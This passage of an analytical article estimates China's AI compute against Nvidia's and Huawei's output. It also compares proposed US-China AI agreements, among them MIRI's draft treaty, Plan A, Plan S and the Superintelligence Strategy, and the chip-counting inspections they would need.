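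Memory is the main limit for now. Only 240,000 of the 2026 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and each is about half as fast as an H100, so they provide about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, is expanding quickly. By one industry estimate, it will devote 30,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory by the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

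With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's expected output. That would be barely more than it made in 2026, when its total included chips with foreign or slower memory. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory as Chinese suppliers could provide, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites a forecast in which Huawei's production capacity also falls relative to Nvidia's, from 5.3% in 2025 to 2.2% in 2027.

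The second limit is the equipment at SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. Because SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, it has to draw fine features in several passes on older ones, which is slower and produces more defects. Its best process fits about half as many transistors per unit area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest chips. For the Ascend 950, Huawei reduced the two processor dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres each, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made replacements for the restricted machines until after 2030.

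In an optimistic scenario for memory production, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, far more than in 2026 but less than a fifth of Epoch AI's median forecast for Nvidia's output in 2028.

These comparisons are based on arithmetic speed. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. By that measure, Epoch AI expects its output to reach about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028, still using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory.

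### How reliable the total is

The low end of ChinaTalk's 90% range, 1.8 million, is the sum of the low ends of the four estimates, and the high end, 4.8 million, is the sum of their high ends. If the errors are unrelated, all four estimates are unlikely to be too low or too high at once, so the range is probably too wide. With Epoch AI's higher smuggling estimate, the total would be about 3 million.

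In the other half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. He also got about 2.8 million, without seeing Zakaria's result. He warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out, and says his method is less precise and relies heavily on guesswork.

An official Chinese figure provides a third check. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports an earlier official figure that referred to 16-bit operations. If the new figure does too, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. This is encouragingly close to ChinaTalk's total of 1.8 million without rented capacity, though the official total may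 count older or slower hardware and leave out some smuggled chips.

At the end of 2025, about 9 or 10% of the world's compute was inside China, and about 14 or 15% was available to Chinese companies. The share inside China has probably fallen since. Nvidia alone will add more compute in 2026 than all the leading designers had sold by the end of 2025. Adding only Nvidia's and Huawei's expected output to the existing stocks would lower the share inside China to about 7%. Including new smuggling and the smaller Chinese designers would raise that figure, and including chips from Google, Amazon and AMD would lower it.

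### The gap between American and Chinese models

The US lead over China is much smaller in test scores than in compute. The best American model leads the best Chinese one by 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023, according to Stanford University's AI Index 2026, as reported by the website *US vs China*. The earlier range may cover several tests, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Scores also move closer together when a test becomes too easy for the best models.

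The gap in revenue is wider. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Revenue is an imperfect measure of quality because it also depends on prices and on where a company can sell.

One disputed explanation for the small gap in scores is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Developers commonly distil their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models this way. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. In November, Reuters reported that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had caught up. Two people familiar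 with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

Those are opinions from unnamed people. A proper test would compare the same model trained with and without the outputs of American models, but Chinese developers have little reason to publish one. Distillation weakens the chip controls because the developer benefits from compute that an American company has already used. It helps less if the developer wants to overtake the strongest model, because there is no better model to copy.

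### Slowed progress or faster substitution

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should keep the controls. Estimates of computing power support the first claim. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, well above the central estimate for all of China, including rented chips. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the efficiency assumed earlier, it would need more than seven months for the 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP training run that Colossus 2 could finish in about twelve days.

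Chinese companies also behave as if chips are scarce. In one alleged smuggling case on Epoch AI's list, chips that the manufacturer priced at about $50 million resold for $103 million. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of leading Chinese developers, reports that compute shortages slow their work. Chinese chips have not fully relieved the shortage. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and returned to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also blames Huawei's chips for a delay to DeepSeek's next model.

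The argument that the controls mainly spurred Chinese substitutes rests partly on Nvidia's lost sales. Baptista and Pan report that Nvidia's shipments to China fell 44% in the first half of 2026, reducing its market share to 34%, while Huawei's share rose to 28%. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls give Huawei a $50 billion market.

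Chinese substitutes are also becoming more capable. They already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. Huawei's software should also improve as it gains customers, because their engineers find faults that Huawei can then fix. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little evidence that a performance gap created by export controls lasts long.

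The controls have both left China short of compute and led it to substitute domestic chips, but so far the shortage is much larger than the substitution. Market share in China is a poor measure of total compute when the controls keep the best foreign chips out, and IDC counts a slow chip the same as a fast one. It is also unclear how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused, since Beijing has favoured domestic chips even when Washington was willing to allow sales of American ones. The controls have limited China's compute far more effectively than they have kept its models from approaching American ones.

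The export controls could limit China's compute less after 2030. Huawei plans to work around SMIC's older equipment by stacking layers of processor circuits, first in phones and from 2030 in its AI chips. Epoch AI doubts that this will close the gap with Nvidia by then, because Nvidia is expected to stack more advanced circuits two years earlier. But the American controls do not cover most of the tools for joining the layers, so China can still import them.

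## What the proposed agreements would limit

Several groups have drafted plans that, unlike export controls, would restrict the United States as well as China. Most of these groups fear *superintelligence*, AI that far outperforms humans at every intellectual task. They worry above all that a company will build it before anyone has solved *alignment*, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon but concedes that people who don't should oppose such plans.

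### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, published a full treaty text in November 2025, titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The MIRI researchers describe their numbers as best guesses and accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

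Its main limits apply to the total compute of a training run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed only with inspectors' approval |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are far below current practice. The forum estimate for the largest models of 2026, 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is 1,300 times the threshold at which the ban begins. At the efficiency assumed earlier, the Colossus 2 data centre would reach the ban's threshold in about fourteen minutes. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models already above it in mid-2025. Companies could keep running those models for customers but could not train larger successors.

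MIRI would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft uses compute as a proxy. It sets the limit low partly to allow for future improvements in algorithms, which have cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. If that continued for three years, a training run just under the limit would produce a model as capable as one that takes about 27 times as much compute today.

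A developer planning a run in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP. US and Chinese inspectors, physically present at the data centre, would then both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Exceptions are possible for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

The draft also limits hardware, because a ban on large runs would mean little if developers could use chips nobody was watching. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared data centre open to inspection. The number follows from the training limits. Suppose 16 H100s run at half their peak speed for a little over a week, or about 630,000 seconds:

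16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 × 630,000 ≈ 10²² FLOP

A small undeclared cluster could reach the bottom of the monitored band in a week, but would need two years to reach the banned level. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limits would affect few hobbyists.

The treaty's cluster limit equals about 253,000 TPP, the unit that American export rules use. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips would exceed it. The remote access rule of November 2026 starts at 12 million TPP, 47 times as much as the treaty's limit.

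Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register of the chips, which it would update every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Moving chips between sites would require approval and 14 days' notice.

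The most contentious part is a ban on research into better methods of training general-purpose AI, ways to spread a training run across many small sites, and improvements in AI chips and their manufacture. MIRI accepts that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argues that a limit on compute alone would fail as algorithms improved. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, which makes this monitoring more feasible than it sounds. A handful of people working on a new idea with ordinary computers would still be very hard to find.

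A technical body would coordinate inspections and could propose changes to the limits. An Executive Council above it would initially consist of only the United States and China, and could act only when both agreed. The council would have to approve any *challenge inspection*, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site. Taken literally, this would let either country block inspections on its own territory, which would largely defeat their purpose. Either country could also stop the council from declaring a violation, ordering a country to give up chips or calling for sanctions.

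Individual governments would therefore do most of the enforcement. A member with credible evidence of a forbidden project could, as a last resort, sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. The council would review the action afterwards, and the other members would promise in advance not to treat a justified attack as aggression. A nuclear power whose data centre had just been bombed seems unlikely to be reassured by that promise.

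The treaty has no end date. MIRI expects the halt could last decades, until alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and governments have dealt with dangers such as misuse and concentrated power. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Even then, other countries could attack its AI projects. Because following these exit terms would mean giving up advanced AI, a country that wanted to race would have a strong reason to skip the notice period.

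The draft allows existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, MIRI judged that they could not do much to advance AI research. That judgment became harder to defend in early 2026, when AI agents took over much of the work of programming. A treaty signed now might also need to limit what finished models may work on, which MIRI expects to be harder to check than training.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends slowing AI development but not halting it for decades. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It presents its proposal, Plan A, as a story running from the present to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the story assumes the American government makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they normally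 would and cheat when it benefits them.

In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029. Each country declares its compute, and all new training stops while the two sides negotiate the details. They take joint control of the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The project expects a small share to stay hidden.

Training resumes in the early 2030s under a limit on model capabilities that both countries raise at the same rate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek still build and sell their own models. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, the countries almost completely stop raising the limit. They then use these systems, confined to secure data centres, to work on alignment and other problems.

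In 2040, if everyone is confident that AI is aligned, governments give it the final say over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, while humans continue to make ordinary policy. Work on superintelligence restarts soon afterwards. Alexander says the quick restart is mainly for the story, and that the AI systems could take until 2100 if they needed to. Without a deal, the project's default forecast is that superintelligence arrives around 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is for changes that might otherwise happen in a single year to take a decade or so.

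Plan A limits the capability of models, which is closer to what people fear than a FLOP count. But it is open to MIRI's objection that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until it has been trained. Raising the limit in small steps would reduce the risk of overshooting it, but the two governments would still need tests that both trusted.

The plan allows compute to grow enormously. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports three worldwide limits on chips for running models, depending on how much privacy users get. Up to 100 billion H100-equivalents could run services that don't promise to delete users' data. That is 5,000 times the compute the leading chip designers had sold by the end of 2025. Another 100 million could run services with a weaker form of privacy. Only 100,000, or 0.5% of the compute sold by then, could run consumer services that keep no data.

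A critic of Plan A objected that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, and that little would stop them from dropping the remaining protections. A Plan A co-author replied that the plan would still work if much more were kept private.

### Publishing the research

The AI Futures Project wants companies to publish the algorithms that MIRI would stop people from developing. *Total research transparency would be nice* proposes that leading companies reveal their methods and give outsiders access to their models. Companies and governments elsewhere could then notice a dangerous idea and ask for a ban.

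Companies would keep the weights of their most advanced models secret. Otherwise a covert project could download a state-of-the-art model, and anyone could remove its refusals to help with weapons. But published algorithms would also help covert projects. The scenario calls one invention, AI that keeps learning after release, "a huge gift" to them. The transparency rule would let such an invention spread. MIRI's ban would prevent that if inspectors could enforce it, but it is probably harder to enforce than the transparency rule.

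The same invention shows how Plan A would settle disputes. A Chinese company makes the discovery in 2031. Chinese regulators see no problem with it, but American regulators want it banned. The US president calls Xi Jinping, and after shouting at and threatening each other, they agree to ban it in both countries.

The critic objects that this gives governments nothing to rely on except their bargaining power, and that neither would accept such a vulnerable position without knowing how disputes would be resolved. The author who replied said that the team had debated adding more structure and would welcome a better idea, but that even a loose arrangement would improve on the status quo. MIRI's draft shows how hard it is to do better, because its formal procedure stops whenever the US and China disagree.

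### Mutually assured compute destruction

If the deal collapsed, the vast data centres built under Plan A would be available for a new race. To address this, the project proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the arrangement, in which China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. Each country's chips would be within easy reach of the other's army, so if the deal ended, each country would destroy its own chips before the other's troops could take them.

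One reader quoted by Zvi could not imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if the reason for choosing Canada was that the United States could easily invade it. Zvi doubts that getting voters to agree would be an especially hard part of the plan if the money were good enough.

Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, says building so many data centres makes sense only if rapid progress during the deal brings large benefits, inspections work, and the threat to destroy the chips is reliable. The third condition looks the least likely to hold, because a government would have to wreck a growing part of its own economy when it most wanted the compute.

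MIRI proposes a more cautious approach to chip production, in which its council could limit the number of AI chips made each year so that no country could build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement. MIRI also considered shutting down chip production and dismantling existing chips, after which a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. It rejected this option because it would sacrifice too many of the benefits of current AI.

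Kokotajlo also supports more modest first steps. In a July 2026 interview with Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, he suggested requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and development. He now thinks the United States should adopt its own rules first and then invite China to match them. He argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so an American slowdown would slow China as well.

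### Plan S

The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with several alternatives, including an unrestrained race and sabotage of China's AI development. Of these, it treats Plan S ("shut it all down") most sympathetically. Under Plan S, countries would stop making frontier AI more capable, and in the best versions would restart only after several years of thought and planning. MIRI's draft amounts to a detailed version of Plan S with a much longer halt.

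The project has two objections to Plan S. Treaties eventually collapse, and the race might then resume in worse circumstances. A long halt also gives a secret AI program more time to catch up. The project thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade, but says people should prefer it if they expect the deal to last and see little safety benefit in building more capable AI early on.

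It is unclear from past treaties how long such a deal would last. Alexander notes that the American-Russian START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. MIRI's commentary cites a more encouraging example, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It came into force in 1970 and still has 191 members, although North Korea left it and built a bomb.

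Plan A also has to last from 2029 to 2040, with almost no increase in capability for the last five years. If Plan S would collapse within a decade, there needs to be some reason to expect Plan A to last longer. Its supporters expect new medicines and rapid economic growth to keep both countries interested in the deal. Those benefits might strengthen it, but each government would also see from them how much more it could gain by getting ahead.

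Nate Soares of MIRI, quoted by Zvi, supports Plan S for a different reason. He expects people who use AI to work on alignment to reach wrong answers and then press ahead. He still thinks trying Plan A might be worthwhile, because it could produce evidence alarming enough to persuade governments to stop. The choice between the plans therefore depends partly on a question that a treaty can't settle, which is whether AI that matches the best human experts can be trusted to help make its successors safe.

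### The Superintelligence Strategy

In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published a plan that needs no treaty. The center's summary, *Superintelligence Strategy* in the AI Safety Newsletter, divides the plan into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

The three call their form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sees a rival's AI project as a threat to its security can sabotage the project. If every state knows this, none should expect to win a race to superintelligence, so none should try. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

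Under the strategy, each state judges for itself when a project has gone too far, without a fixed FLOP threshold or a joint council. This avoids years of negotiation, but a government might consider a foreign company's ordinary commercial training run an attempt at world domination.

In *On the rationality of deterring ASI*, Hendrycks proposes that states reduce this danger by telling one another in advance how they would escalate, building AI data centres far from cities and giving rivals some view of what happens inside the data centres. The last measure starts to resemble a treaty. MIRI left a rule about distance from cities out of its draft, partly because it thinks governments could usually shut down a data centre without much harm to people nearby.

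The strategy deals with chips mainly under nonproliferation, which targets terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track chips much as they track material for nuclear weapons, by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and using features that reveal a chip's location. This tracking would not limit how many chips the United States or China could own. The two governments could cooperate on it while still competing, since neither wants terrorists to have powerful AI.

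Under competitiveness, the strategy warns governments against relying entirely on Taiwan for crucial chips. More chip plants elsewhere would make a war over Taiwan less damaging to the AI industry. Treaty inspectors would also have more plants to monitor.

### Shared tests and advance notice

Lighter schemes would restrict only the release of models, not their training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a rule that would let developers release a powerful model widely only after someone had evaluated its risks to international security and found them manageable. Each state would need a way to check that the other was following the rule.

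MIRI suggests that the US and China develop shared standards for testing whether AI could help someone make biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and for publishing model weights. Both governments have good reason to keep terrorists from getting such help, and shared tests would not require either to give up compute.

Countries might share test results without sharing the models. Under MIRI's treaty, the technical body would test some models in its own facilities or in monitored data centres and give governments a summary. Other members would not get access to the models unless the owners agreed. A lighter agreement could use the same arrangement, although a company might object to showing its best model to inspectors from a rival country.

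MIRI also describes a series of steps towards its full treaty, and the early ones could serve as agreements on their own. The two countries would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Later they would open secure channels between senior officials and give advance notice of major training runs and releases. They would also exchange confidential annual reports on the purpose and abilities of their most important AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. The existing incident channel covers a small part of this list.

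A rule about release doesn't cover models that a company keeps to itself. The company could use such a model to design a better one and repeat the process without releasing anything. The AI Futures Project's list of early policies includes a partial remedy, a limit on how far a company's internal models may get ahead of those it offers the public. But checking that limit would require much more access than a safety test before release.

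### The proposals compared

MIRI's draft also represents Plan S here, because the AI Futures Project describes Plan S only in outline.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A | Superintelligence Strategy | Shared testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs, undeclared chip clusters and some research | The capability of models | Projects that threaten a rival, and rogue actors' access to chips | Wide release of untested models |
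| Unit | FLOP and H100-equivalents | Model capability | No fixed unit | Test results |
| Who inspects | American and Chinese inspectors, with a joint technical body | Each side's auditors, with outside scrutiny of published research | Rival states watch one another | Each state, or a joint body |
| What happens to a violator | Sanctions or loss of chips, with sabotage or military force as a last resort | Bargaining between governments, then destruction of compute if the deal collapses | Sabotage | No agreed penalty |
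| How it ends | When members judge superintelligence safe to build, potentially after decades | Handover to aligned AI around 2040 | No end date | No end date |

### What the proposals take from export controls

MIRI's draft uses terms from American export rules. It defines an H100-equivalent by its total processing performance, calculated with the formula in those rules. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would have a presumption of denial. The research ban also has an American precedent in the rule that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner can count as an export.

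MIRI's draft and Plan A also rely on the concentrated supply chain that makes the export controls possible. Alexander says something like Plan A's control of new chips already exists, and the deal would tighten it and let both countries take part in the audits. He considers this easy because the important companies are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". That phrase arguably overstates the control either country has over Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. MIRI pays more attention to Taiwan. Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and MIRI suggests a similar arrangement for its chip plants.

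Both plans would use sales records to find chips already in circulation. For chips that never left the United States, inspectors would have to get those records from Nvidia and its distributors.

The plans differ most in how they treat third countries. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, some other country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The draft would therefore deny AI chips and the equipment to make them to countries that don't join. Those countries would also need permission to buy most other modern chips, including the processors in recent phones. They could still rent AI chips in member countries under supervision, although members could withdraw that access too.

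Plan A relies more on rewards. Countries that followed the rules would get data centres on their territory, access to advanced AI and a share of the wealth it produced, but little real say in decisions. Hendrycks and his colleagues reserve the strictest exclusion for terrorists and rogue actors. Shared tests don't require excluding anyone, although a country outside the scheme would undermine them if it released a dangerous model.

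China's position would change most under MIRI's draft. Its companies could normally buy Nvidia's best chips for declared data centres. The Executive Council would have to approve every transfer of chipmaking equipment, so the US could continue to block China from getting the most advanced machines. China could also veto sales to American factories, such as the sale of a Dutch lithography machine to a plant in Arizona.

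## Counting the chips

MIRI's draft and Plan A both need a count of each country's chips, but nobody has one. ChinaTalk estimates that China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents. It is confident that this total is right within an order of magnitude, but "would be shocked" if it were much more accurate. Plan A expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips.

World totals are somewhat more reliable. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, Epoch AI builds them from earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts and the press, and warns that public data can be fragmented and incomplete. These totals count chips sold, but a treaty requires knowing where the chips are now.

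### Declarations and inventories

In the first step of Plan A, in 2029, the big data-centre owners and their suppliers, including the chip factories, publicly declare what they have bought and sold. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), a consultant's summary of the plan, the first round covers companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million. Within a year it extends to every company with more than 0.001% of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. Analysts from many countries review the declarations, and the US and China send inspectors to each other's sites.

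MIRI's draft sets a much lower threshold, at clusters of 16 H100s. A high threshold is easier to administer, but a government could spread chips among companies too small to have to declare them. About 180 companies just under Plan A's limit could together hold 500,000 H100-equivalents. If they bought the chips openly, the sellers' records would still show the purchases, so inspectors need records from both buyers and sellers.

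With those records, inspectors could draw up a balance for each country:

Missing chips = opening stock + chips made + imports − exports − chips destroyed − closing stock

Nuclear inspectors do a similar calculation for uranium and plutonium. Suppose a country declares 20 million chips, makes 1 million, imports 500,000, exports none and destroys 200,000. Inspectors should then find 21.3 million, and if they find 21.2 million, 100,000 are missing. They would need a separate balance for each model of chip, or an owner could swap fast chips for slow ones without changing the total. The opening stock is the weak point, because the calculation never includes a chip that its owner leaves out of the first declaration and that appears in no seller's records.

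Inspectors would also have to visit the data centres and compare serial numbers with the register. They could check a random sample. If 1% of the entries were false, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This check detects registered chips that are missing from the racks. To detect unregistered chips, inspectors would have to draw serial numbers at random from Nvidia's sales records and ask to see those chips. If 0.25% of the chips in those records had gone to a secret project, a sample of about 1,200 would have the same 95% chance of including at least one of them.

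A missing chip doesn't prove that a government is cheating. In Plan A, about 1% of the compute sold can't be traced to a final location, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or because owners had scrapped the chips. If ordinary losses ran at that rate, a sample of 1,200 would include about twelve chips missing for ordinary reasons as well as the three from the secret project, and inspectors would have no obvious way to tell them apart.

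### Resale, repair and disposal

Better records after the sale would reduce the ordinary losses. Plan A would require government permission to resell AI chips, and MIRI's draft requires approval to move them between sites. When a technician replaces a faulty board, the old one should go to the manufacturer or a registered workshop, which should log its serial number.

Disposal is probably the easiest of these to abuse. Suppose China had 30 million H100-equivalents and retired 5% of them each year, or 1.5 million. False disposal certificates for a third of those would give a hidden project 500,000 H100-equivalents, although the chips would be old and some worn out. Inspectors would therefore have to watch owners destroy the chips, or at least collect enough of the remains to identify them.

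Plan A assumes that analysts will later find half of its untraced 1% by spotting data centres in satellite images. For the rest, both governments offer cash and a legal amnesty to anyone who comes forward. That seems sensible for a company with smuggled servers, which now has good reason to keep quiet about them, but it would not tempt a project that the government itself was hiding.

### Where export records help and where they fail

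American records are most useful for foreign chips that China bought legally. ChinaTalk estimates that about 1.8 million H100-equivalents were inside China at the end of 2025, 460,000 of them bought legally. Sellers' records could therefore account for about a quarter of the total. Licence files would cover even less, because Nvidia had designed most of the legally bought chips to fall outside the licensing rules.

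Licensed H200 sales could have raised the documented share of chips inside China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the January 2026 rules would let Chinese buyers obtain just under a million H200s. If all of them had arrived and nothing else had changed, the documented share would have risen to about half, but actual sales were much smaller.

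A quarter of the 1.8 million chips were smuggled. The manufacturer has records of their production and first sale, so inspectors can learn that a chip is missing, but not where it went.

The other half comes from Chinese designers, mainly Huawei, and no foreign monitor was present when the factories made them. ChinaTalk's 90% range for these chips is 540,000 H100-equivalents wide, more than the entire hidden project that Plan A assumes. Huawei and its manufacturers presumably know the real number, but American inspectors would have to audit their records or trust their figures. Foreign suppliers offer a partial check on the older chips, which used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea, but that check will disappear as Huawei switches to Chinese parts.

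Chips that Chinese companies own in other countries pose a separate problem. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, found it unclear how many chips had gone to these companies' foreign subsidiaries through a gap in the rules as orders from Southeast Asia surged (FDD 2026). A treaty register would need to list each chip's owner and location. Otherwise, China and the host country might both count the same chip, or each might leave it to the other to declare.

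### Counting America's chips

China would also have to check the American stock, and export records would give it almost no help. The same percentage error would leave far more chips uncounted there. If the United States held 72% of a world stock of 200 million H100-equivalents, matching its share of shipments since 2022, missing 1.5% of its chips would leave out about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, more than there were in China at the end of 2025.

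In practice the American error might be smaller. A few listed companies with audited accounts own most of the chips, and their largest sites are easy to spot. But Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, so many of those chips have no outside buyer whose records China could compare with the maker's. Chinese auditors would have to rely on records from TSMC, the packaging plants and the memory suppliers.

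Inspectors would also need access to the data centres. Plan A depends on the United States admitting Chinese inspectors, but it treats a refusal as plausible. In Plan C, one of several alternative futures it describes, talks fail because the United States won't let them in.

### Watching the factories

New chips are easier to count, because inspectors can start before anyone has lost or hidden them. Plan A would require factories, buyers and data centres to register with their governments and submit to inspection, according to Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Auditors in the factories would confirm that each chip went to a licensed data centre.

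The United States already collects some of this information under its export rules. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that, under the January 2025 foundry rule, many advanced processors can be exported without a licence only if approved chip designers or manufacturers provide attestations. The rule covers processors made with the 16/14-nanometre process or anything finer, including chips unrelated to AI. A treaty could build on these attestations, but China would be very unlikely to accept them if only American officials could read them.

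At a packaging plant, a monitor could compare the number of chips coming out with the number of memory stacks going in. If a plant receives 600,000 stacks and each chip needs six, it should produce at most 100,000 chips. If it ships 95,000 and reports 5,000 as defective, inspectors need to see the 5,000, because a plant manager could divert working chips by reporting them as defective.

The same monitoring would have to cover Huawei's suppliers, including the plants that make its memory. Alexander argues that new chips are easy to control. That is probably true of counting them, as long as both countries let the auditors in and keep making chips in a few large plants.

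### Plan A's arithmetic

The AI Futures Project expects the world to have about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. *Introducing Plan A* says inspectors could track down 98.5% of existing chips, using power consumption to find the large sites and customer records for the rest. The obvious calculation for what remains is:

200,000,000 × 1.5% = 3,000,000

Yet in the plan's story of a covert Chinese project, the project has only about 500,000, or 0.25% of the world's compute. The two figures differ by a factor of six, and the likeliest reason is that they refer to different stocks. Alexander first applies the 98.5% to all existing chips, and a little later to China's chips alone. If Chinese companies held 15% of the world's compute, about the share they had access to at the end of 2025, the calculation becomes:

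200,000,000 × 15% × 1.5% = 450,000

That is close to the number in the story, but the result depends heavily on China's share. At 7%, roughly the share inside China now, the result would be 210,000, and a project of 500,000 chips would have to hide 3.6% of the country's total.

Alexander's 1.5% may instead be a pessimistic estimate of the share of the world's AI compute that China could divert covertly. In its analysis of covert programmes, the project estimates that a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The upper end of that range is close to Alexander's number.

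| Plan A figure | Stock it applies to | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% untracked | World, 200 million | 3 million |
| 1.5% untracked | China, if it holds 15% of the world's | 450,000 |
| 1% of sales untraced at first | World | 2 million |
| 0.5% still untraced after satellite searches | World | 1 million |
| 0.1% to 1.4% diverted by China | World | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| Hidden project in the story | | 500,000 |

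The analysis of covert programmes also gave a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States detects the diversion. That is three times the 500,000 in the story. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* is meant as a recommendation, with predictions of its effects, so all these shares are forecasts of how well a competent count would go, and nobody has tried one. A negotiator would be wise to plan for 1.5 million and treat 500,000 as a fairly good outcome.

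The stock of 200 million is approximate. Hamamoto equates 0.001% of world compute with 2,800 H100-equivalents, which implies a stock of 280 million, perhaps because the threshold applies later in 2029. Using that figure would make every amount in the table that comes from a percentage 40% higher.

The untraced 1% of sales also wouldn't all go to a hidden project, since it would include broken chips and small batches scattered among many owners around the world. But Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling into China by the end of 2025, 660,000 H100-equivalents, already exceeds the 500,000 in the story. Most of those chips are presumably doing ordinary commercial work, and inspectors could find them if Beijing cooperated. If it didn't, the chips needed for the hidden project would already be in the country.

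### Why the starting date matters

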